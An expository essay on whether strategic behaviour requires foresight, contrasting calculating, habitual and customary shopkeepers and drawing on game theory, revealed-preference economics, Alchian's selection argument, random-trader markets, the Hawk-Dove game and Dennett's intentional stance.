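# Strategic behaviour with and without foresight: must an agent represent consequences in order to act strategically?

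## The question: can behaviour be strategic without foresight?

Strategic behaviour is behaviour suited to a situation in which results depend on how others act or respond. Examples include setting a price against a competitor, bidding in an auction, bluffing at cards and guarding a territory. Economists, biologists, psychologists and philosophers all study it, but they disagree about what an agent needs to count as strategic. Some require only that the behaviour fit the incentives. Others also require foresight, meaning that the agent worked out what its actions would lead to and chose them for that reason. The difference matters little for a general planning a campaign, but a good deal for animals, firms that run on custom, people acting out of habit and computer programs that set prices, because all of these can do what a good strategist would do without themselves working out the consequences.

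A shopkeeper who has the only grocery on a street earns 10 a year when he has no competitor. Each year a new trader may open nearby for that year. The shopkeeper can then leave his prices alone and share the market, which earns him 5, or cut them and fight, which earns him 2. Judged by that year alone, fighting is a mistake. But if traders who have seen a fight stay away, one fight in the first year earns him 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 over three years, while sharing every year earns him 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

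Suppose three such shopkeepers, in three towns, all cut their prices whenever a rival opens. The calculating shopkeeper does so because he has worked out the consequences. The habitual shopkeeper has fought some rivals and shared the market with others. He did well in the years after a fight, and now he cuts prices whenever he sees a new shop, without calculating anything. The customary shopkeeper does what grocers in his town have always done, and nobody there remembers why. Grocers who shared the market earned less and lost their premises to tenants who could pay more, so the practice of sharing died out. An observer would see the same behaviour in all three towns.

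The three behave differently when the rivals change. Traders start to arrive from abroad, a new one each year, and none of them can know about earlier fights. A price war now brings no benefit after the year in which it happens. Once the calculating shopkeeper learns where the newcomers come from, he redoes his sum. Fighting this year and sharing afterwards gives 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, while sharing throughout gives 15, so he shares with the first foreigner who opens.

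The habitual shopkeeper has to lose money before he stops fighting. His past has left him with what amounts to a score, or stored value, for each response, say the average yearly takings that went with it, which is 22/3, or about 7.3, for fighting and 5 for sharing. These stored values rank the actions but hold no information about what the actions lead to, so they change only with new results, not with news about the newcomers' origins. If each bad year pulls the score for fighting a fifth of the way towards the new result of 2, it drops from 7.3 to 6.3, then to 5.4, then to 4.7, which is below the score for sharing, and he gives up after the third price war. The customary shopkeeper may never give up, in which case the street's custom changes only when a tenant who shares, and earns 5 a year to his 2, outbids him for the premises.

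Unlike the other two, the calculating shopkeeper represents consequences. He has an inner state that stands for what an action would lead to, can be mistaken, and helps determine whether he takes the action. The possibility of mistake belongs in the definition. If he wrongly believed that the foreigners had heard of his last price war, he would go on fighting just as the others do, and his false belief would explain it. The customary shopkeeper need not believe anything false about price wars; he keeps fighting out of custom, even though it is no longer profitable. Because the same behaviour can occur with or without foresight, a quick change of behaviour is good evidence of foresight but not proof. A grocer whose inherited custom was to fight locals and share with strangers would have changed on the same day without foresight.

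### The language of games

Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, supplies most of the vocabulary. *Philosophy of Game Theory*, by Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, defines a game as consisting of players, the strategies open to each, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs, or utilities, measure how much a player values a result. By convention they include everything the player cares about, such as guilt or sympathy as well as money.

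When results are uncertain, the theory ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Comparing actions in this way before acting is planning. The calculating shopkeeper could hardly have been certain that a fight would deter later rivals. Let *q* be the probability that it keeps both away, and suppose that otherwise both come and he shares with them. Fighting in the first year is then worth 22*q* + 12(1 − *q*), or 12 + 10*q*, which is more than the 15 from sharing if *q* exceeds 0.3. With the foreigners, *q* is zero, so fighting is worth only 12.

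In game theory, a strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does in every situation the game could produce, including those that never arise. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen give the example of a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. Even if she takes the detour, her strategy is incomplete unless it specifies whether she would have bought a bun on the other road. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whose objection they report, pointed out that ordinary plans of action don't cover such cases. He proposed treating the part about choices she won't face as the other player's belief about what she would do. So a strategy in this sense need not be a plan that anyone has in mind, and part of it may be another player's belief. As long as only locals open shops, one rule ("cut prices whenever a rival opens") describes all three shopkeepers. The calculating man's full rule also has a clause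 about foreigners, but his responses to local rivals will never reveal it.

A best response is the action that does best for a player, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. Suppose the game lasts a single year, and a rival gains by sharing, loses in a price war and gets nothing by staying away. In one equilibrium, the rival opens and the shopkeeper shares. In another, the shopkeeper's rule is to fight any rival, so the rival stays away. The shopkeeper loses nothing by having this rule because he never has to act on it. Game theorists still distrust this second equilibrium because the threat is empty. If a rival opened anyway, the shopkeeper would get 5 by sharing and 2 by fighting, so he would share.

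That reasoning is a problem for the calculation of 22 against 15. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, retrace an argument by the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store that meets a fixed number of rivals in turn. When the store meets the last rival, it has no later ones to deter, so it shares the market. The last rival expects this and opens regardless of what happened before. Fighting the second-to-last rival would therefore deter nobody, so the store shares there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier rival, back to the first. If everybody knows the payoffs and reasons perfectly, the calculating shopkeeper should never fight.

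A little doubt restores deterrence in Kreps and Wilson's model. Suppose the rivals think it just possible that this shopkeeper likes a fight for its own sake. Sharing even once would show them that he doesn't, so even a shopkeeper who hates price wars has a reason to keep the suspicion alive. Let *b* be what a rival gains by sharing, on a scale where a price war costs him 1 − *b*. With *n* rivals still to come, the next one stays away if he thinks the probability that the shopkeeper likes fighting is above *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half, a suspicion of one in ten keeps out every rival until only three remain, because 1/10 is more than (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 but less than (1/2)³ = 1/8. The shopkeeper's payoffs also fit the model if we subtract the 5 he gets by sharing and divide by the 3 that a fight costs him, which gives 0 for sharing, −1 for fighting and 5/3 for a year alone. Milgrom and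 Roberts (1982) similarly found that a price war that loses money on its own can be rational against early entrants, because the reputation it creates deters later ones.

Deterrence in the example thus depends on what the rivals expect. The customary shopkeeper can do what they expect without trying to shape their expectations, since he would fight the last rival as readily as the first.

Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium, one that involves reasoning and one that does not. Both appear in the last pages of his doctoral thesis and he published them nowhere else, as Harold Kuhn pointed out at the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). In one, an equilibrium is the outcome that a "rational" prediction of the players' behaviour would give. In the other, which Nash called "mass action", members of large populations play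 the game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies work. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes his statement that these players need neither full knowledge of the game nor "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". Copying successful neighbours, or repeating what worked last time, can lead a population to an equilibrium, but in some games the population cycles indefinitely.

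### Two views and two demands

The mathematics doesn't settle which of the shopkeepers is behaving strategically. On the outside view, all three are as long as their rivals are local, because their behaviour fits the incentives as a strategist's would. Their thinking explains how the behaviour arose but doesn't determine whether it is strategic. This view is sensible, since a trader deciding whether to open across the road wants to know if the shopkeeper will fight and may not care why. Once the foreigners arrive, the habitual and customary shopkeepers no longer count as strategic even on the outside view, because they keep fighting when it no longer fits the incentives.

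On the inside view, only the calculating shopkeeper ever behaved strategically, because only he planned from the consequences he expected. The other two shopkeepers' behaviour was a good fit because of past takings or the closure of other people's shops. On this view, the episode with the foreigners exposed a difference that already existed.

The positions this report calls the "outside view" and the "inside view" have other names elsewhere. The closest pair in the philosophy of economics is behaviourism and mentalism. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs in social science are only constructs for redescribing what people do, and mentalism, which they defend, as the view that such states are as real as electrons. Other writers speak of externalism and internalism. The match is not exact, because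 someone could grant that the calculating shopkeeper has real beliefs and still deny that he needs them to be strategic. In forecasting, the same labels have unrelated meanings. Taking the outside view means estimating from the record of similar cases, and taking the inside view means estimating from the details of the case at hand.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two requirements for being strategic, that an agent attend to the effects of its own actions and that it model the other agents. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, find both in the technical literature. Most authors they survey call an agent strategic if it pursues its own utility based on explicit, probabilistic beliefs about what others will do. Some reserve the word for agents that consider the effects of their own actions. Wright and Leyton-Brown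 remark that, in this usage, the distinction between strategic and nonstrategic agents makes sense even for an agent that is alone.

Foreseeing the effects of one's actions and modelling other agents are separate abilities, and an agent can have either without the other. A shopkeeper might notice that quiet years follow price cuts, and cut his prices to get a quiet year, without thinking about how his rivals make decisions. His neighbour might predict exactly what the shop opposite will charge tomorrow and set the most profitable price in response, without considering that her price will influence who opens a shop next year. The dispute over foresight is primarily about the effects of one's own actions. Modelling others matters because, in a game, many of those effects depend on other people's decisions. The first shopkeeper doesn't model those decisions, so his prediction will fail when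 the people change and price cuts no longer lead to quiet years.

### Three meanings of rationality

The word "rational", which both sides use, causes similar confusion. DesRoches and Wells (2019), in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, observe that it covers several overlapping ideas and is more like contested words such as "freedom" than plain ones such as "inflation". In 2006 the biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three of its meanings. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational if the agent reached it by reasoning. Economists usually call choices rational if they are consistent with one another, so that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. It doesn't matter what the options are or how the person came to choose them. Biologists call behaviour rational if it promotes fitness, the passing on of genes, in the circumstances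 in which the species evolved.

A creature can satisfy one of these and fail another. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a comment on work by Kacelnik and two colleagues, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) conclude from that work that the economists' consistency conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. Some animals occasionally choose a food source that yields less energy than the best one available, which lets them check whether the environment has changed. Their choices look inconsistent, but the sampling benefits them. Conversely, an animal that always preferred the less nourishing of two foods would be consistent, but it would eventually starve.

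The customary shopkeeper shows the same split. After the foreigners arrive he is still consistent, because he fights every time, and an economist could describe him without contradiction as a man who enjoys price wars. But he no longer does what keeps a shop open, which is the nearest thing to fitness in his trade, and he never met the standard of process. The calculating shopkeeper meets that standard even when he reasons correctly from a false rumour and ruins himself. Evidence that an agent is rational in one sense is therefore, by itself, little guide to whether it is rational in the others, and much of the argument over strategic behaviour depends on which sense each party has in mind. The inside view concerns process, while the outside view developed in two disciplines with different tests, consistency of choice in economics and fitness in biology.

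## The outside view in economics: theories of choice that leave out the mind

Nobody can observe utility, the satisfaction that nineteenth-century economists assumed people maximize. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, in Samuelson's terms she reveals a preference for the first. His main condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never reverses this by buying the second basket on a day when she could have afforded the first.

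For example, a shopper might spend 100 on bread and cheese on each of two trips. Bread costs 2 and cheese 1 on the first trip, and the prices are swapped on the second. If she buys 40 bread and 20 cheese on the first trip, and 20 bread and 40 cheese on the second, she breaks the axiom. Each basket would have cost only 80 on the other trip, so on each trip she could have afforded the other basket but didn't choose it. If she buys 20 bread and 60 cheese first, and 60 bread and 20 cheese second, she obeys the axiom, because each basket would have cost 140 on the other trip, more than she spent.

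In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition so that it also excludes longer cycles, in which a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. If her purchases satisfy the stronger condition, an economist can construct a utility function that they maximize. The function summarizes what she buys. She may have weighed up the baskets, but she would also satisfy the condition if she spent half her money on each food because her mother did.

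Leonard Savage, an American statistician, extended this approach to uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from choices among acts, such as placing a bet or opening a shop, whose results depend on facts the person doesn't know. His axioms require the person to rank all acts consistently and to ignore any result that two acts share when choosing between them. If two market stalls would each lose 10 in the rain, a trader's choice between them must stay the same when the loss in the rain rises to 50 for both. The other axioms mainly separate how much the person likes a prize from how likely she thinks she is to win it, and make the comparisons fine enough to yield numbers.

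Savage proved that if a person's choices obey the axioms, they always maximize expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities, apart from the choice of the scale's zero and unit. An observer can find the probabilities by offering bets. If a grocer would rather win 30 when a rival opens this year than win 30 when a fair coin lands heads, he is choosing as if the probability of a rival opening were above one half. The theorem shows that such numbers can describe the pattern in his choices, but not that he holds that probability or any other.

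Other numbers can describe the same pattern if we drop Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Suppose the grocer is indifferent between winning 30 if it rains tomorrow and winning 30 if it doesn't. On Savage's assumption, he gives rain a probability of one half. But he might instead give it a probability of one third and value money twice as much on a rainy day, when he sells little. The two bets would still be equally good to him, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

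The three shopkeepers who cut their prices against new rivals fit this account. An economist who sees one of them cut prices against a local rival, and assumes that he maximizes his income, will infer that he thinks the probability of deterring later rivals is above 0.3, the point at which cutting prices becomes profitable. The economist would infer this about all three, although only the calculating shopkeeper has estimated any such probability.

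Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended this indifference to mental processes against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans and psychological experiments to revise the theory of choice. They held that economists may take ideas from psychology, but that evidence about the brain cannot refute standard models, which make claims about choices and none about the brain. A critic writing on the economics website Econlib (2006) accepted the principle, since a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but thought that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to separating economics from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues instead that the standard theory has content which no observation of choices can reveal, and that economists therefore already use other evidence. The grocer's bets on the weather, for example,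 do not reveal whether he expects rain or merely needs money more when it rains, so an economist would do well to ask him.

### Behaving as if one had calculated

Even if economists can ignore mental processes, they need a reason to expect behaviour to fit their theory. Friedman gave the best-known defence in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), using the example of leaves, which grow more densely on the sunny side of a tree. He hypothesised that leaves are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given the position of its neighbours, and knew the physics needed to find it. The hypothesis correctly implies that the difference in density shrinks or vanishes on a northern slope. Leaves know no physics, but the hypothesis claims only that their density is the same as if they did.

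An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls. If asked how he does it, he may say that he "just figures it out", and he may also trust in a rabbit's foot. Friedman thought such answers were irrelevant to the explanation, as was a businessman's account of how he sets his prices. An as-if explanation accounts for behaviour by a calculation that the agent need not perform, and Friedman judged it by whether its predictions came true.

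Friedman's confidence that firms behave as if they maximized profits rested partly on competition. A firm may make its decisions by "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but it prospers when they happen to agree with profit maximization and loses money when they don't. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made this argument but reached a more modest conclusion. Firms survive if they make a profit, which requires only that they be better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Alchian added that "maximize your profit" isn't a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. One plan may offer a higher average return but a greater risk of loss than another, and an owner trying to follow the instruction would not know which to choose.

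To show how much selection can do by itself, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving later, though none of the drivers knows. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, without any driver changing course.

The same reasoning covers a rise in wages. Suppose half the workshops in a trade use 8 workers and machinery that costs 10 a day, while the other half use 4 workers and machinery that costs 55. Each sells its daily output for 105. At a daily wage of 10, their costs are 90 and 95, so both kinds make money. At a wage of 12, their costs are 106 and 103. The workshops with 8 workers lose money and eventually close, and the average workforce falls from 6 to 4, as it would if the owners had calculated that labour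 had become too expensive. Yet every owner could truthfully answer a questionnaire by saying that he never adjusts his workforce to wages. Alchian concluded that such questionnaires cannot test the economists' theory, because foresight by firms is sufficient but not necessary for its predictions to hold.

Long success is also weak evidence of foresight. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who has led since the first toss. A firm that has prospered for a century may have been lucky in the same way, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started out and what risks they took.

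### Random buyers and random traders

In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker showed that one of the most familiar results in economics, that demand falls as the price rises, doesn't require buyers to reason or have any purpose. Suppose each of many buyers has 100 to spend and picks at random among the combinations of bread and other goods that use up the money. At a price of 2, a buyer can afford at most 50 units of bread, and random picks average half of that, 25. At a price of 4, she can afford at most 25, and the average falls to 12.5.

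Peck (2006) gives a formula for this in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*. If *I* is income, *p* the price and *a* the average share of the budget spent on the good, average purchases are *aI*/*p*. For Becker's buyers *a* is one half, but demand slopes downwards for any *a* between zero and one. A utility maximizer who always spent the share *a* on the good would buy exactly these average amounts. The average purchases therefore pass Samuelson's test, even though the buyers have no preferences.

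Becker offered the result in support of standard theory. As DesRoches and Wells read him, he wanted to separate the rationality of markets, which concerns economists, from that of households, which need not concern them. But the result also weakens the case for that theory, as *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) points out, because falling demand can no longer count as evidence that buyers maximize anything. The essay adds that it is odd to keep an assumption because it is unnecessary. It traces the result to institutions, above all to the rule that people cannot spend more than they have. With unlimited credit, the arithmetic would no longer apply.

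*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) reports that the economist Israel Kirzner denied that Becker had eliminated rationality, because Becker's buyers also take prices as given. Somebody still has to set those prices, and in a market that Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder described in 1993, the random agents did this too. The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder 2022) describes how the study came about. Twelve traders, mostly business students, each knew only what a unit was worth to them or what it would cost them to supply. Their prices soon settled in the low eighties, close to the theoretical range of 82 to 86.

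Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with twelve copies of a one-line program. As a seller, it asked for a random amount between its cost and 200. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value to it. It had no memory and didn't learn. The only restriction was that it could not offer to trade at a loss. The gain from a trade is the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, and this market captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains, practically the same as the students' market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this figure. They found and corrected many bugs, but the result didn't change.

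A simple example shows why random bidding does so little damage. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at some smaller amount *v*. Each buyer bids at random up to his own value, and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid very close to *v*, so the first buyer loses the unit if he bids below *v*, which happens with probability *v*. The market then forgoes a gain of 1 − *v*, so the expected loss is *v*(1 − *v*). This is never more than 1/4, so the market achieves at least 75 per cent of the possible gain on average. The loss stays small because the wrong buyer is likely to win only when he values the unit almost as much as the first buyer does. Sunder gives the same floor of 75 per cent for auctions in which only buyers name prices, and 81 per cent for a double auction with repeated rounds. If the double auction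 stops after one round, the expected figure is only 50 per cent, because many profitable trades never take place.

Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. If every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values a unit at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers, competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50. Random traders will instead trade at prices anywhere between 50 and 100. Every buyer still gets a unit, so the market is perfectly efficient, but the buyers pay too much. When Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a simple form of machine learning, prices came much closer to those in experiments with people.

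Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the original prices converged at all. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 among random traders, 1.70 among people, and 1.74 among programs that planned their offers. These programs estimated from past offers how likely a new one was to succeed, then made the offer with the highest expected gain. The comparison shows that market rules and random offers are not enough to produce stable prices. It doesn't show that planning is necessary, since Cliff and Bruten also made prices much more stable with simpler learning.

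Gjerstad and Shachat also object to treating the ban on losses as a market rule. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but he doesn't know what the good is worth to her, so he can't stop her from bidding more than that. They are right, and Sunder himself describes the restriction as a weak form of individual rationality. It is still very far from foresight, since in the simulations it is a fixed limit on a random number, and a human trader could follow it out of custom.

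These markets do not, however, contain strategic agents without foresight. In the example with costs of 50, a buyer who bids at random up to 100 wastes money, since a seller would soon accept an offer slightly above 50. Her behaviour doesn't fit her incentives, so she isn't strategic on either the outside or the inside view. Becker's result and the random traders show that an orderly market is poor evidence about the people in it. They support economists who want to leave psychology out of their theory of markets, but they are little evidence on whether a single agent can be strategic without foresight. Alchian's surviving firms are better evidence, because each firm's behaviour comes to fit its incentives.

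### Where circumstances leave little choice

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn examined where rational choice theory works best. The theory explains behaviour as the pursuit of given ends under constraints. According to Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they found it most credible under scarcity, when circumstances severely limit what people can do. An observer can then work out people's interests from their position, and would expect anyone else in that position to act the same way. Firms in competitive markets are in this situation, as are political parties, whose behaviour is much easier to predict than that of individual voters.

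Satz and Ferejohn also drew on James Scott's work on peasants who live at the edge of starvation and avoid risk. Suppose a family needs 50 sacks of grain a year. One crop always yields 60, while another yields 100 or 40 with equal probability, an average of 70. But a family that plants the second crop starves in the first bad year, and seven out of eight such families will starve within three years. An observer who knows these figures can predict what the surviving families plant without asking whether they fear hunger, follow their parents or obey a priest.

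Satz and Ferejohn accept that beliefs and desires exist and sometimes explain what people do. But they argue that under tight constraints many different states of mind lead to the same conduct, and the environment eliminates those that don't, so an account of one particular state of mind adds little. They also warn against building a theory of human psychology on these cases, since a miller who buys the cheapest grain because he would otherwise go bankrupt may choose his holidays quite differently.

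### What consistency leaves open

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that consistency is far too weak a test of rational choice. A person who always did the opposite of what would achieve her aims could be consistent. Apparent inconsistencies may also disappear when we describe the options differently. Suppose a guest declines an apple when it is the only one in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. If we describe her options only as an apple or nothing, she prefers nothing in the first case and an apple in the second. But perhaps she thinks it rude to take the last one, and if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate option, her choices are consistent. An economist who could redescribe options without limit could make any behaviour consistent. To decide which description is right, he needs some idea of what the guest had in mind.

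Samuelson's test can be easy to pass even when the options stay fixed. Suppose the shopper with the bread and cheese had picked a basket at random on each trip. She would break the axiom only if each basket she picked was also affordable on the other trip. A third of the baskets she could have picked on each trip meet that condition, so she would break the axiom one time in nine and look like a maximizer the other eight. Testing a shopper at more sets of prices makes the test harder to pass. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and concludes that the as-if defence of the theory is weak.

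Economists can answer that they seldom rely on consistency alone. They usually add a claim about the agent's goal, such as profit for a firm or money in an experiment, and the theory then rules out a lot of behaviour. For example, the customary shopkeeper's books would show that his price wars against foreigners lose money, however consistent they are. This answer works well for firms, whose accounts measure success independently. It works less well for shoppers and voters, because observers mostly have to infer their goals from the same choices the theory is meant to explain.

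### When conditions change

Friedman judged theories by their predictions, and critics of as-if explanations ask why an explanation that has predicted well so far should keep doing so in new conditions. His discussion of falling bodies illustrates the difficulty. The formula for a fall in a vacuum predicts quite accurately how long a compact ball takes to drop from a roof, but it fails for a feather or for a ball that falls from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. Friedman replied that every hypothesis specifies the circumstances in which it works, and that scientists revise this specification as they gain experience. He admitted that he didn't know what those circumstances were in the case of the leaves.

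Physicists don't have to wait for the formula for falling bodies to fail, because they have a more general theory that includes air resistance and explains many of the formula's errors. A comparable theory of a shopkeeper would have to explain what produces his prices. Writers who, like Dietrich and List, take beliefs and preferences to be real would look for that explanation in his reasoning. The hypothesis that he acts as if he were maximizing his income fitted all three shopkeepers while their rivals were local, but it gave no indication that two of them would later fight the foreigners.

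Alchian's argument supplies part of an answer, since selection is a real mechanism that economists can study without knowing anybody's thoughts. If grocers who lose money also lose their premises, sharing will tend to spread on a street where all the newcomers are foreign. But Alchian recognised that selection works only on what firms try, so economists can predict which of several practices will do better, but not that the best possible practice will appear. And if conditions keep changing, an owner cannot compare this year's result with last year's and improve step by step. Trial and error then becomes a matter of "survival or death". An economist who relies on selection can therefore predict which way the street will change, but not how soon, because that depends on how the owners make decisions.

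## The outside view in biology: strategy produced by natural selection

Natural selection works on animals and plants much as Alchian's competition works on firms. The argument is easier to make in biology than in economics, because organisms inherit much of their behaviour and the number of offspring measures success whatever the organism wants. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher used selection to explain why many species produce about as many males as females, even when most males never mate. Suppose a generation of 20 males and 80 females has 100 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average 5 young and the females 1.25. A son therefore gives his parents, on average, four times as many grandchildren as a daughter, and any inherited tendency to have sons will spread until males are no longer scarce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's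 *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the field to this argument, in which the best strategy depends on what the rest of the population does.

A parent who wanted grandchildren and knew the figures would also have chosen sons, but she would have compared the consequences before acting. Selection involves no such comparison. Animals behave in different ways, and those whose behaviour has better results leave more young that behave the same way. Past results take the place of a forecast, which works as long as the future resembles the past.

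### Hawks and Doves

Males of many snake species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer clash antlers but don't attack an opponent that has turned away. Biologists used to explain such restraint by the good of the species, but an animal that fought without restraint would apparently win more mates, and its descendants would take over. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) showed that restraint can benefit the individual. The paper simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. "Hawk" always fought dangerously, "Mouse" fled from any dangerous attack, and "Retaliator" fought dangerously only in reply. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points and a Mouse 19.5, so the population would not stay all Hawks. A population of Retaliators could persist, because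 no other strategy did better there, although Mouse did equally well.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed a simpler version with two strategies, now known as the Hawk-Dove game. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. If winning the prize adds 2 offspring and an injury subtracts 4, two Hawks that meet earn (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each on average, because each is equally likely to win or be injured. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 2 and the Dove earns 0. Two Doves each have an even chance of winning the prize, so each earns 1 on average.

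| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If a share *p* of the population are Hawks and animals meet at random, a Hawk earns −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p* on average, and a Dove earns 1 − *p*. When half are Hawks, both types earn 0.5, so their shares stay the same. When 60 per cent are Hawks, Hawks earn 0.2 and Doves earn 0.4, so the share of Doves increases. When 40 per cent are Hawks, Hawks earn 0.8 and Doves earn 0.6, so the share of Hawks increases. As long as both types are present, selection pushes the population back towards equal numbers.

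The replicator equation describes this movement:

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*W*ₕ − *W̄*)/*W̄*

Here *W*ₕ is the average fitness of Hawks and *W̄* is the average fitness of the whole population. The Hawks' share grows in proportion to its present size and to how far Hawks do better than average, and shrinks if they do worse. If every animal would have 10 young without any contests, a population with 60 per cent Hawks will have about 59.5 per cent in the next generation. If there are no Hawks, *p* stays at zero, because selection can multiply only types that are already present.

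A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of mutants that use another. Write π(*x* | *y*) for the payoff to strategy *x* against strategy *y*. Then σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ,

π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

So a mutant must either do worse than σ against σ, or do equally well against σ but worse than σ against other mutants. Any strategy σ that meets this condition is a best response to itself, and therefore a Nash equilibrium. Playing Hawk half the time meets the condition in the second way. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, but it does better against mutants than they do against each other. It earns −0.5 against mutants that always play Hawk, who earn −1 against each other, and 1.5 against mutants that always play Dove, who earn 1.

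Each animal might play Hawk in half its contests, or half the animals might be Hawks all their lives. In the second case no animal uses the stable strategy, which exists only as a proportion in the population and so is very different from a plan in somebody's head.

Real contestants usually differ in some way, and Maynard Smith and Parker found that a difference can settle a contest even if it affects neither the prize nor the fighting. Suppose each animal is the first to find a territory in half its contests, and all of them play Hawk when first and Dove when late. Each earns 2 as owner and 0 as latecomer, an average of 1, and nobody gets hurt. A mutant that always plays Hawk earns 2 as owner and −1 as latecomer, an average of 0.5. One that always plays Dove also averages 0.5, because it earns only 1 as owner by sharing the territory and 0 as latecomer. The animals need only detect who came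 first to follow this rule, though an observer might say that they respect property. The opposite rule, under which owners give way to newcomers, would be just as stable.

Natural selection can also produce deterrence. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal might benefit from a madness that others cannot fake, and gave the example of male elephants in musth, a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the face. Other elephants avoid them, and the males may keep some of the status they gain. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a shopkeeper profits if his rivals suspect that he likes fighting. The elephant gets the same benefit without thinking about its reputation.

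### Reasons that nobody has

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance supports the outside view. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. A person playing against a chess program does this when she predicts its next move by asking which move would be best for it, without looking at its code. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) says that Dennett sees no sharp line between really having beliefs and behaving as if one had them, because what matters to him is whether the stance is useful.

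Dennett's other idea is the free-floating rationale, a reason that explains a behaviour even if nobody has ever thought of that reason. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will get more food without competitors. This explains the behaviour because chicks that left the eggs alone were less likely to survive. The reason applied long before any biologist put it into words, and the chick doesn't need to know it.

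An animal may not respond to the thing that makes its behaviour worthwhile. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. The benefit is probably avoiding predators. But the plankton respond to light, so an experimenter with a lamp should be able to move them around a tank with no predators.

The intentional stance is as unreliable in new conditions as Friedman's as-if explanations. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), and jbkjr conceded in reply that predicting behaviour in such conditions requires further assumptions about what produces it.

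*Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of the prey, and they seem to survey the ground before they set out. Experiments that Okasha cites found that they were following a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although someone taking the intentional stance would credit them with a plan. The plan and the rule lead to the same route on ordinary ground, but only the rule would predict the spider's mistake where the lines are misleading.

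### When an organism can count as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, distinguishes two types of agential thinking. In type 1, biologists treat the organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce, while in type 2 they treat natural selection itself as the agent, for example by saying that Mother Nature chose or designed a trait. He thinks the case for treating the organism as the agent is stronger.

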